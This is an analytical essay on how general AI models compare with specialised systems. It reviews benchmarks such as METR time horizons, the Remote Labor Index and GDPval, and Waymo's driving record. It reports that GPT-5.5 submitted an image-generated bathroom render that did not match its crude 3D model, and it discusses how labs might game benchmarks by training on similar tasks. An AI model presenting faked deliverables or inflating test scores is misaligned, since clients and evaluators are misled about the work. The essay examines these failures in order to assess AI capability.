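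Even when a proof is correct, people still have to work to understand it. When OpenAI published three further results on 26 October, its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and described asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

### Proteins, weather and chess

People who need to know a protein's shape still use AlphaFold or a similar system. AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. It also uses the sequences of related proteins, because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together as species evolve. A general model can generate an explanation of this method, but generating text is a clumsy way to calculate the positions of thousands of atoms.

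Weather forecasting has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the input is millions of measurements of wind, temperature and pressure. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from about 40 years of past weather. It could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and it beat the leading European forecast, a physics simulation run on a supercomputer, on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. In 2025, the European forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside the simulation.

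In chess, the specialised system has the advantage of speed. Stockfish, a free chess engine, examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer and plays far better than any human. A general model that reasons about each move in words examines very few positions in the same time.

These leads do little to stop a general model from doing a biologist's or a forecaster's job. An agent that can run programs can also run Stockfish, look up a protein in AlphaFold's public database or read the output of a weather model, just as a human professional would. It still has to know which tool to use and notice when the result makes no sense. In mathematics, general models already use Lean, which was at the centre of AlphaProof's search, to check their work.

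### Waymo and the job of driving

In driving, the specialised system does most of the job itself. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself. It also drives only in areas it has chosen, so we can't infer from the figure how the cars would manage on a snowy mountain road.

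On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's self-driving cars from the state's freeways. Several had driven into construction zones, and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then stopped freeway rides across the country, its second halt of the year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

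The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Road closures make up a tiny share of the 270 million miles, so a car could mishandle many of them and still have an excellent average crash rate. Driving through a closure also depends on working out what other people want. A human driver who meets an odd arrangement of cones can usually guess what the road crew intended.

Waymo could respond by narrowing the job its cars do, but an employer can't always divide a role so neatly. Waymo's cars continued to serve city streets, and people still clean and charge them and give remote guidance when the software can't handle a situation.

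The example shows that AI can take over most of a role without a general model, as we would expect from Drexler's argument for bounded services. But Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and seventeen years of work on one job can make sense when millions of people do that job in much the same way. Nobody will spend that long on a system for the finance manager at Toner's research centre. For most office roles, the realistic choice is between a general model and a person, either of which might use some specialised tools.

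Researchers have also begun to apply general models to driving. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini. It planned routes through traffic well from camera images, but it could process only a few frames at a time, did not use the laser and radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power. Delay is also a problem, because if a model takes two seconds to decide to brake, a car going 65 miles an hour travels 58 metres in that time. Developers can use a large model to train a smaller, faster one, but the result is then a specialised system.

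### Why the lead differs between fields

In the financial results, small models beat GPT-4 on headlines and contracts. Both are text, so the rule that general models win on text and lose on other data is only a rough guide. Those two tasks had a fixed set of labels and plenty of labelled examples, which suit a small trained model very well. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might win, but it would have to win by enough to justify its price. A firm that sorts millions of headlines a day may care more about the cost of each one than about the last two percentage points of performance.

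General models have overtaken AlphaProof but not Stockfish, even though AlphaProof could practise against Lean and Stockfish can play endless games against itself. Easy simulation or search therefore doesn't determine whether a specialised system stays ahead. The difference may be that a chess engine gains by looking at an enormous number of positions, each for a tiny fraction of a second. In a proof, one good idea can save a great deal of searching, so it is worth spending a long time on each.

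Speed is a harder barrier for general models to overcome when an answer is needed immediately, as in driving. If the result can wait an hour, the general model has time to call the specialised system, so it matters much less which one is better at the calculation.

### Products built around a general model

Many products that look specialised, such as Harvey's legal platform, are general models with a scaffold around them. Building a scaffold is much cheaper than training a model, and the developer can keep it when a better model arrives. Some of the competition between general and specialised systems is therefore between products that may contain the same model and differ mainly in their scaffolds.

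A good scaffold, the software built around a model, can make up for a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics problems. Their system generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits programs from each in turn. o1-ioi had used a similar procedure, but o3 did not need it. A stronger model can therefore make a scaffold unnecessary for its own users, while the scaffold remains valuable to people who want to run a model themselves.

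Investors worry that the labs' next models will put companies that sell single-purpose systems out of business. Ng, in *Don't Believe The Hype!*, expects some "thin wrappers" to disappear but thinks a large set of applications will survive for a long time, partly because developers have only inefficient ways to make a model learn from repeated exposure to a particular task. A new employee improves after a few weeks of corrections, but for a model, somebody usually has to collect the corrections and build them into the product.

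His reason seems good for products that contain knowledge the labs don't have, and weak for those that consist mostly of clever prompts. Medprompt's biggest single gain came from having GPT-4 write out its reasoning, which newer models do without being told. Medprompt also used a stock of questions with known answers, which a customer would still have to supply.

Since the scaffold affects the score, an insurer choosing between a specialist invoice checker and Claude would learn more from its own test than from a vendor's. It could give both systems the same price lists, past invoices and computation, then count the overcharges each one misses.

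## Timed task tests and tests of judgement

The insurer's own test would show which invoice checker to buy now, but much less about how fast general models are approaching whole jobs. Once two models both score close to 100% on the same invoices, the test can't show how much better one is than the other. METR gets around this by sorting tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Results measured in hours can keep rising as long as someone can make longer tasks, and they put models from different years on one scale.

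### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each had written instructions and a program that scored the result. One of the easiest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

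Those lengths come from more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals who knew the field but not the particular project. METR pays such testers bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), so the times tend to be short. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which stops one very slow person from dominating. If three people take 30 minutes, an hour and two hours, the length is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. Where METR has no usable times, a researcher estimates the length.

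Each model then attempts every task several times, usually eight, inside a scaffold, and the scoring program records a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of success *p* falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of time, so going from one minute to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

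Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The long tasks are 16 times as long and the odds are 16 times worse, so *β* is 1 and every doubling of length halves the odds. The odds are even at 60 minutes, which is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is

$$h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

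which gives 15 minutes here, as it should. If success fell off more gradually, with *β* at 0.7, the same one-hour horizon would go with an 80% horizon of only about eight minutes. The real calculation uses all the tasks at once and picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large group of similar ones.

A one-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for an hour, as people often assume, and models usually finish much faster than people do. In a note for METR (2026) on the method's limitations, one of its main developers also warns against handing over every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

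METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% reliability, which is what many employers would want. The note estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of task lengths. It would also take almost perfect marking. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a flawless model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon grew at a similar rate.

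METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, enlarged the task set to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision changed the estimated time horizons of models METR had already tested.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | 95% range, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
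| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

METR gets the ranges in the last column by drawing a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones many times and recalculating the horizon each time. The ranges are wide, but they were wider on the original tasks, where the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours.

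The older models mostly came out weaker on the revised tasks and the newer ones stronger, which made progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024, but stayed at seven months over the whole period since 2019. The choice of tasks can therefore change the estimated pace by about a fifth, even when the models are largely the same.

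By March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. On a new, harder set of checkable tasks, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

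Going from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months after March 2025 would be a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than METR's figure. This is only a rough check, because the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. By either estimate, the original paper's seven-month doubling time is now far too long.

### How sure are the human times?

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the human times behind it, and METR has few of these for long tasks. In January it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the lengths across all 228 tasks are experts' estimates.

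A research note on modelling choices from METR (2026) estimates how large the errors in task lengths are likely to be. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors probably inflate the horizons of the best models, because the largest values in a set of noisy estimates tend to be too high. Some of METR's "20-hour" tasks are therefore probably much shorter. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, although METR stresses how uncertain that is. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

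There is also an error in the opposite direction, because METR leaves out testers' failed attempts. If a tester gives up on a task after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. METR excludes these attempts because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures would raise horizons by 28–47%.

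The choice of people to time matters even more. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with METR's own programmers on repairs to METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A repair that takes a contractor an hour might take one of METR's programmers between 3 and 12 minutes. The models' horizons fitted the contractors' times better than the programmers' times. The useful horizon is therefore likely to be much shorter than the published one for an employer thinking of replacing an experienced member of staff, and closer to it for an employer who would otherwise hire a freelancer.

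Most of this makes little difference to the estimated pace of progress. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis in several ways, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons themselves were much less stable. They would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another.

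The two results are consistent. If METR's time estimates for every task are too long or too short by the same factor of 2.3, every model's horizon is off by that factor too, and the time between doublings stays the same. A horizon of 27 hours could then be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. That is a wide range, but a factor of 2.3 in either direction is only about 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

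An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious, because estimates for the newest models depend most on those tasks. METR's note on limitations credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, with the worry that METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025 if it has consistently misjudged the long tasks that nobody timed. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and real progress would be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

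### Few long tasks, and practice on similar ones

Because there are so few long tasks, one or two lucky passes can greatly change a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* made this criticism when Claude Opus 4.5 was new, noting that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. It also argued that a lab could raise its score by training on machine learning and cybersecurity exercises.

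METR looked into a case where this might have happened. It had published about 15% of its tasks and asked that nobody train on them. Most models do about equally well with or without these tasks, but Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR counts only the private ones. Nearly all the difference comes from a handful of long machine-learning problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and Opus 4.5 had never solved.

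Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these problems. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other problems of the same kind, where the aim is to make a program faster or a model more accurate. METR concludes that the model's scores were probably genuine and that the case mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. That seems right, but a 40% drop is larger than most of the differences between rival models that people argue about.

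Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out, and METR doesn't try to. Keeping tasks private prevents a model from learning the answers, but doesn't stop it from training on many similar ones. Labs train their models extensively on tasks with automatic scoring. METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that to completely avoid overestimating real-world performance, it would have to make more realistic practice environments than the labs do, "which is hard".

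How much this matters depends on the job. A programmer who has done a thousand similar exercises really is better at that kind of work, and so is a model. But the 27-hour figure is misleading when applied to work that labs can't turn into exercises, such as the Georgetown finance job.

Because there are few long tasks, the results are also sensitive to the curve fitted to them. In an example from METR's note on modelling, Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be very easy. If METR counts every task under 15 minutes as passed, the model's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to nine, even though its results are now better. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so failures on easy tasks make it slope gently, and a gentler slope reaches 50% at a longer task length. Tasks of 50 or 100 hours would show more clearly where the far end of the curve lies, but METR's set stopped at about 30.

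In that example, the 80% horizon instead nearly doubles, to over two hours. Across the other reasonable curves that METR tried, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. In March METR also corrected a mistake of its own that had made the curves slightly too flat and lengthened recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Most of these changes leave the estimates inside the published ranges, which are wide.

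### Is a longer task a harder one?

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems passed it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time instead of assuming a steady rate.

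Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. On average, a 25-minute task was barely harder for an AI than a three-minute one. So moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian hid some groups of tasks and predicted the results, their curves did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used.

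METR had also tried flexible curves, but they didn't improve its results. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve to each model, which left little data for each curve, whereas they use one curve shape for all models.

Their finding affects estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than those for 2026, because it mainly concerns systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and today's models passed that range long ago. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their estimate of each system's underlying ability without converting it into human time, the result almost matched METR's chart.

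This problem is more worrying for the longest tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily between, say, 30-hour and 300-hour tasks. If difficulty again barely rises over part of that range, measured time horizons will shoot up while the models improve only slightly. If it rises steeply, real improvement will look like stagnation. The past trend can't settle this. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable growth curves fit METR's results about equally well and then diverge sharply, so any date forecast by extending the trend depends heavily on which curve is used.

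Outside software, the link between a task's length and its difficulty is often weaker. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long jobs in ordinary computer programs that require reading the screen and clicking. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour. An agent can fail a short task by misreading a menu. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and got sensible rankings of models, but it treats the time horizons as summaries of one benchmark and does not claim that they are constants of the model.

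The length of the horizon also varies widely between kinds of work. METR's follow-up work found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. The gap between software and computer use is five to seven doublings, so if computer use improved at the current software rate, it would be about 19 to 24 months behind software. That delay matters more to a firm with an urgent problem than to somebody choosing a career. The measure fits freelance projects badly, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to far shorter horizons in data from inside OpenAI and Google.

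Even within software, METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. METR rated each task on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and conditions that change during the work. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above eight. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, so there was no sign of a plateau at these fairly low levels of messiness.

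A larger problem may be that automatic scoring misses flaws in the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions follow-up work in which agents' performance dropped substantially when METR scored it holistically instead of with an algorithm. A program can pass every test and still be so messy that no colleague would want to maintain it, and somebody has to read the code to find that out.

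### Tests of judgement

METR's November update included work of this kind, such as a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is a large part of the METR staff's job, so they are well placed to judge the designs.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also states that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now produce work that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements can both be true if the bar is a minimum standard, because a competent but unexciting proposal could meet it without being one that a researcher would choose to run. Most likely,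 the best models no longer produce bad designs but have yet to produce one that METR wants.

In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations.

These results are evidence that a gap remains between checkable tasks and judgement tasks, but not that it is permanent. Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that sceptics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He says that tasks differ by degree in how easy they are to check, and that the usual training methods still work on the hard-to-check ones but take longer. He thinks AI is about two years behind on them. METR's results fit his first point quite well, since models improved on its hard-to-score tasks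 as well as on the checkable ones.

These grades provide little evidence about the two years. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in 12 months is real progress, but two grades are too few to calculate a doubling time. The next step, from borderline to reliably useful, might take six months or five years. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

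Models do much better on research problems that a program can score. METR's task set includes several open-ended machine-learning engineering problems that should each take an expert about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half its attempts on each of four of these problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of those four and in 86% of its attempts on the other, according to METR's note on modelling.

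Differences in feedback probably explain part of why models that do so well on these problems design evaluations that METR doesn't want. A model trying to make a program faster can try a change, time the result and drop a bad idea straight away. Someone designing an evaluation may not find out that it is pointless until a colleague reads it, or until a model passes it with a trick unrelated to the skill being tested.

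The engineering problems also gave the model a much narrower range of choices. METR had already chosen the goal and decided what would count as success, so the model only had to decide what to try next. To design an evaluation, the model had to work out what was worth measuring. That depends partly on what METR has already measured, what it has tried and abandoned, and what its researchers are worried about this year. A newly hired researcher would struggle with this too, and would spend the first few weeks asking colleagues.

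The standards also differ. The model only has to reach a fixed score on the engineering problems, whereas METR's staff judged each design by whether they would find it useful. Many evaluations designed by people would presumably not meet the staff's standard.

If this explanation is right, AI could take over much of a junior researcher's work well before it can run a research group, because someone else sets the junior researcher's question and results come back within hours. The same would apply in other fields. For example, a model might become excellent at improving an advertisement whose sales figures arrive every evening while it is still poor at deciding what the company should sell.

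METR could test the explanation by letting a model revise its designs over several rounds of comments from the researchers. If the designs became useful after two or three rounds, the model had mainly lacked feedback and local knowledge, both of which an employer can supply. If they stayed mediocre, somebody at METR would still have to come up with the ideas.

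## Tests on complete paid projects

Finished freelance jobs can be used to test AI in many trades, not just in METR's field of designing evaluations, because each job comes with a client's brief, a price and a result that somebody paid for. In 2025 a team from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, collected 240 such jobs and gave them to AI agents to redo from scratch. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and its first results.

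### How the Remote Labor Index works

The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. After dropping unsuitable samples and adding some work from elsewhere online, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, product design, architecture, music and data analysis. In total, the projects had taken professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Half took less than 11.5 hours, but some took over 100, which raises the average to 28.9.

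An AI agent receives the brief and the client's files and must hand in everything the client ordered. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, judging as a reasonable client would. The agent may leave out minor items that the professional also left out. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which most of the evaluators decide that the client would accept the agent's work and that it is at least as good as the professional's.

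The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because nearly every project failed. Two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that the researchers rechecked every success themselves. They also rechecked 50 projects for work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected and found none. With so small a sample, the true share of such mistakes could still be as high as 5.8%, more than double the best score at the time.

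The researchers left out projects that need physical work, a team or conversation with the client, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. AI might do badly at many of these. But the researchers also left out content writing, because models could already do many of those projects. The automation rate therefore doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

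Evaluators also had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that this tilts the test towards pictures, video and 3D models.

Only ten of the projects are public, which makes it hard for a lab to train on the rest but also hard for outsiders to check the test. Epoch AI's catalogue entry for the test, *Remote Labor Index*, has the review mark "Not enough info".

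### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, did acceptable work on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. The failures were often crude, such as a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

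Scores have risen a lot since then. The rates below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in mid-2026, and from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
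| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5 at first scored 16.1%. That score covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had the remaining results, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

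Scale Labs gives no margins of error, but with 240 projects, the 95% ranges from chance alone would be about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for Manus. The rise is therefore much too large to be luck. The ranking of the early agents means little, because 2.5% and 2.1% differ by a single project. The leaderboard doesn't cover models newer than Fable 5, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

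The conditions also changed between the first round and the latest one.

| | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed per project | 1 hour by default | 24 hours |
| Spending on AI per project | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little of it installed in advance | A Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs |
| Hardware for rendering and video | No dedicated chip mentioned | A powerful graphics chip when needed |
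| Checking | Left to the agent | A second agent acts as critic |

The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

The test set-up clearly caused some of the early failures. Agents without a desktop had to rely on a separate AI tool for video, and Brand and Burnham note that this tool was bad at rendering text. Agents with a desktop needed a less capable substitute for Photoshop, which doesn't run on Linux. They also weren't always able to use the desktop, and GPT-5 scored lower with one (0.8%) than when it worked only through typed commands (1.7%).

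It isn't possible to say exactly how much of the later gain came from the models, because the leaderboard has no older model rerun under the new conditions. Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first agents but still scored only 3.75%, so those two changes didn't achieve much without a critic. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with a critic, yet Fable 5 scored almost twice as high. It had three times the budget, but mainly because it costs more per word. Most of that last near-doubling is probably due to the model, while much of the rise from 4.17% to 8.33% may be due to the set-up.

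Which of the two improved matters for forecasting, even if it doesn't matter to a client, because developers can't repeat the gain from adding a critic for the first time.

Professionals charged $200 or less for half the projects. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 limit on every attempt, each acceptable result would cost about $950, because roughly five out of six attempts fail. Actual spending was lower, since the researchers set the limit high enough that most projects didn't reach it. But the client would also have to pay somebody to check which attempts had succeeded.

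### A bathroom that looks finished

In one architecture project, the client supplied measurements, site photographs and a scanned plan from the property register. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, options for the furniture layout, and photorealistic renders (images computed from a 3D model) of the redesigned bathroom. If the 3D model follows the measurements, a builder can build the room shown in the renders.

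GPT-5.5 submitted a render that looked good, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was a set of misshapen blocks without surface detail. The picture therefore didn't reliably represent the client's bathroom, and nobody could use it to check whether the door would hit the basin. If the client had asked for a view from the window, GPT-5.5 would have had to generate another picture, which might not have matched the first. This is worse than an ugly but accurate render, because the client might not notice the problem until the builder arrives.

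Of the three newest systems, Fable 5 produced the most accurate plan and the most detailed model, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept its work as finished. The Center reached the same verdict on Fable 5's work for a client who wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of a rectangular one. Fable 5's design was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were rounded in a way that looked careless.

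A jeweller might be able to fix the prongs fairly quickly, but the ring still scores zero, as an empty file would. This is the right rule for work that is supposed to be end-to-end, though it hides a lot of progress in producing drafts that a professional could use. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked evaluators which of two AI deliverables was closer to completing the project. Newer models generally won these comparisons, even when no agent had an automation rate above 2.5%.

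Newer models' scores show the same gap between nearly finished and finished work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 public tasks based on long professional workflows with verifiable results. The top-ranked model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a score of 77.4% but a pass rate of only 45.9%. If many of the failures in the Remote Labor Index are also near misses, the automation rate could rise quickly once models stop making a few common mistakes. It could also stall if each project has its own small mistakes, like the careless prongs.

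### Why the automated judge was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an agent that opens both sets of files and judges whether a client would accept the AI's work. They adjusted the agent's pass mark on four older systems until its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. Then they used it to evaluate two models that had not been part of that adjustment.

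| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The close match on the older systems was weak evidence that the judge was accurate, because the researchers had set the pass mark to produce that match. Older agents also made mistakes that are easy to spot, such as leaving out a file. To catch the faked bathroom render, a judge has to open the 3D project in the right program and look at the geometry. Agents are still bad at using such programs, so the judge has the same weakness as the agent whose work it marks.

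The critic may have made the AI judge's scores less accurate. If an agent revises its work until an AI critic finds no more faults, it will tend to remove the faults that an AI can detect and leave the ones that only a person would notice. An AI judge would then score such work too highly. The Center could test this explanation by having the judge score work that the same models produced without a critic.

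The judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it could still help a developer decide which of two versions is better. But employers can't rely on it to find out how much of the work is good enough to use.

The work will also become harder to judge as it improves. Evaluators in the first round needed only 11 minutes per project on average, largely because the errors were glaring. Mazeika and colleagues expect later evaluations to take longer and evaluators to agree less often.

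### Long projects were not harder

METR's time horizons rely on models failing more often on tasks that take people longer. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by the hours professionals spent on them, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. The models had too few successes to establish the exact trend, but the results showed no sign of the decline needed for a time horizon.

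A model's time horizon can be a misleading guide to how it will perform on freelance projects. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, but the model completed 4% of the freelance projects, half of which took a professional less than 11.5 hours.

The time a task takes a person is a reasonable guide to how hard it is for a model when the tasks are similar, as most of METR's are. Freelance projects vary too much for this to work. Transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a professional and still be too hard for current models, while some digital art that would take a person hours takes a model minutes. An employer deciding which projects to hand over first should therefore consider what the work involves, not just how long it takes.

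### GDPval

AI models score far higher on *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of paid work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. The researchers chose the occupations in those sectors with the highest total wages, among those done mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

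In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards, and hands in an Excel file.

Experts in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. They could sometimes guess, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

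In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI designed the test and published these scores, but its own model did not come first in the original paper.

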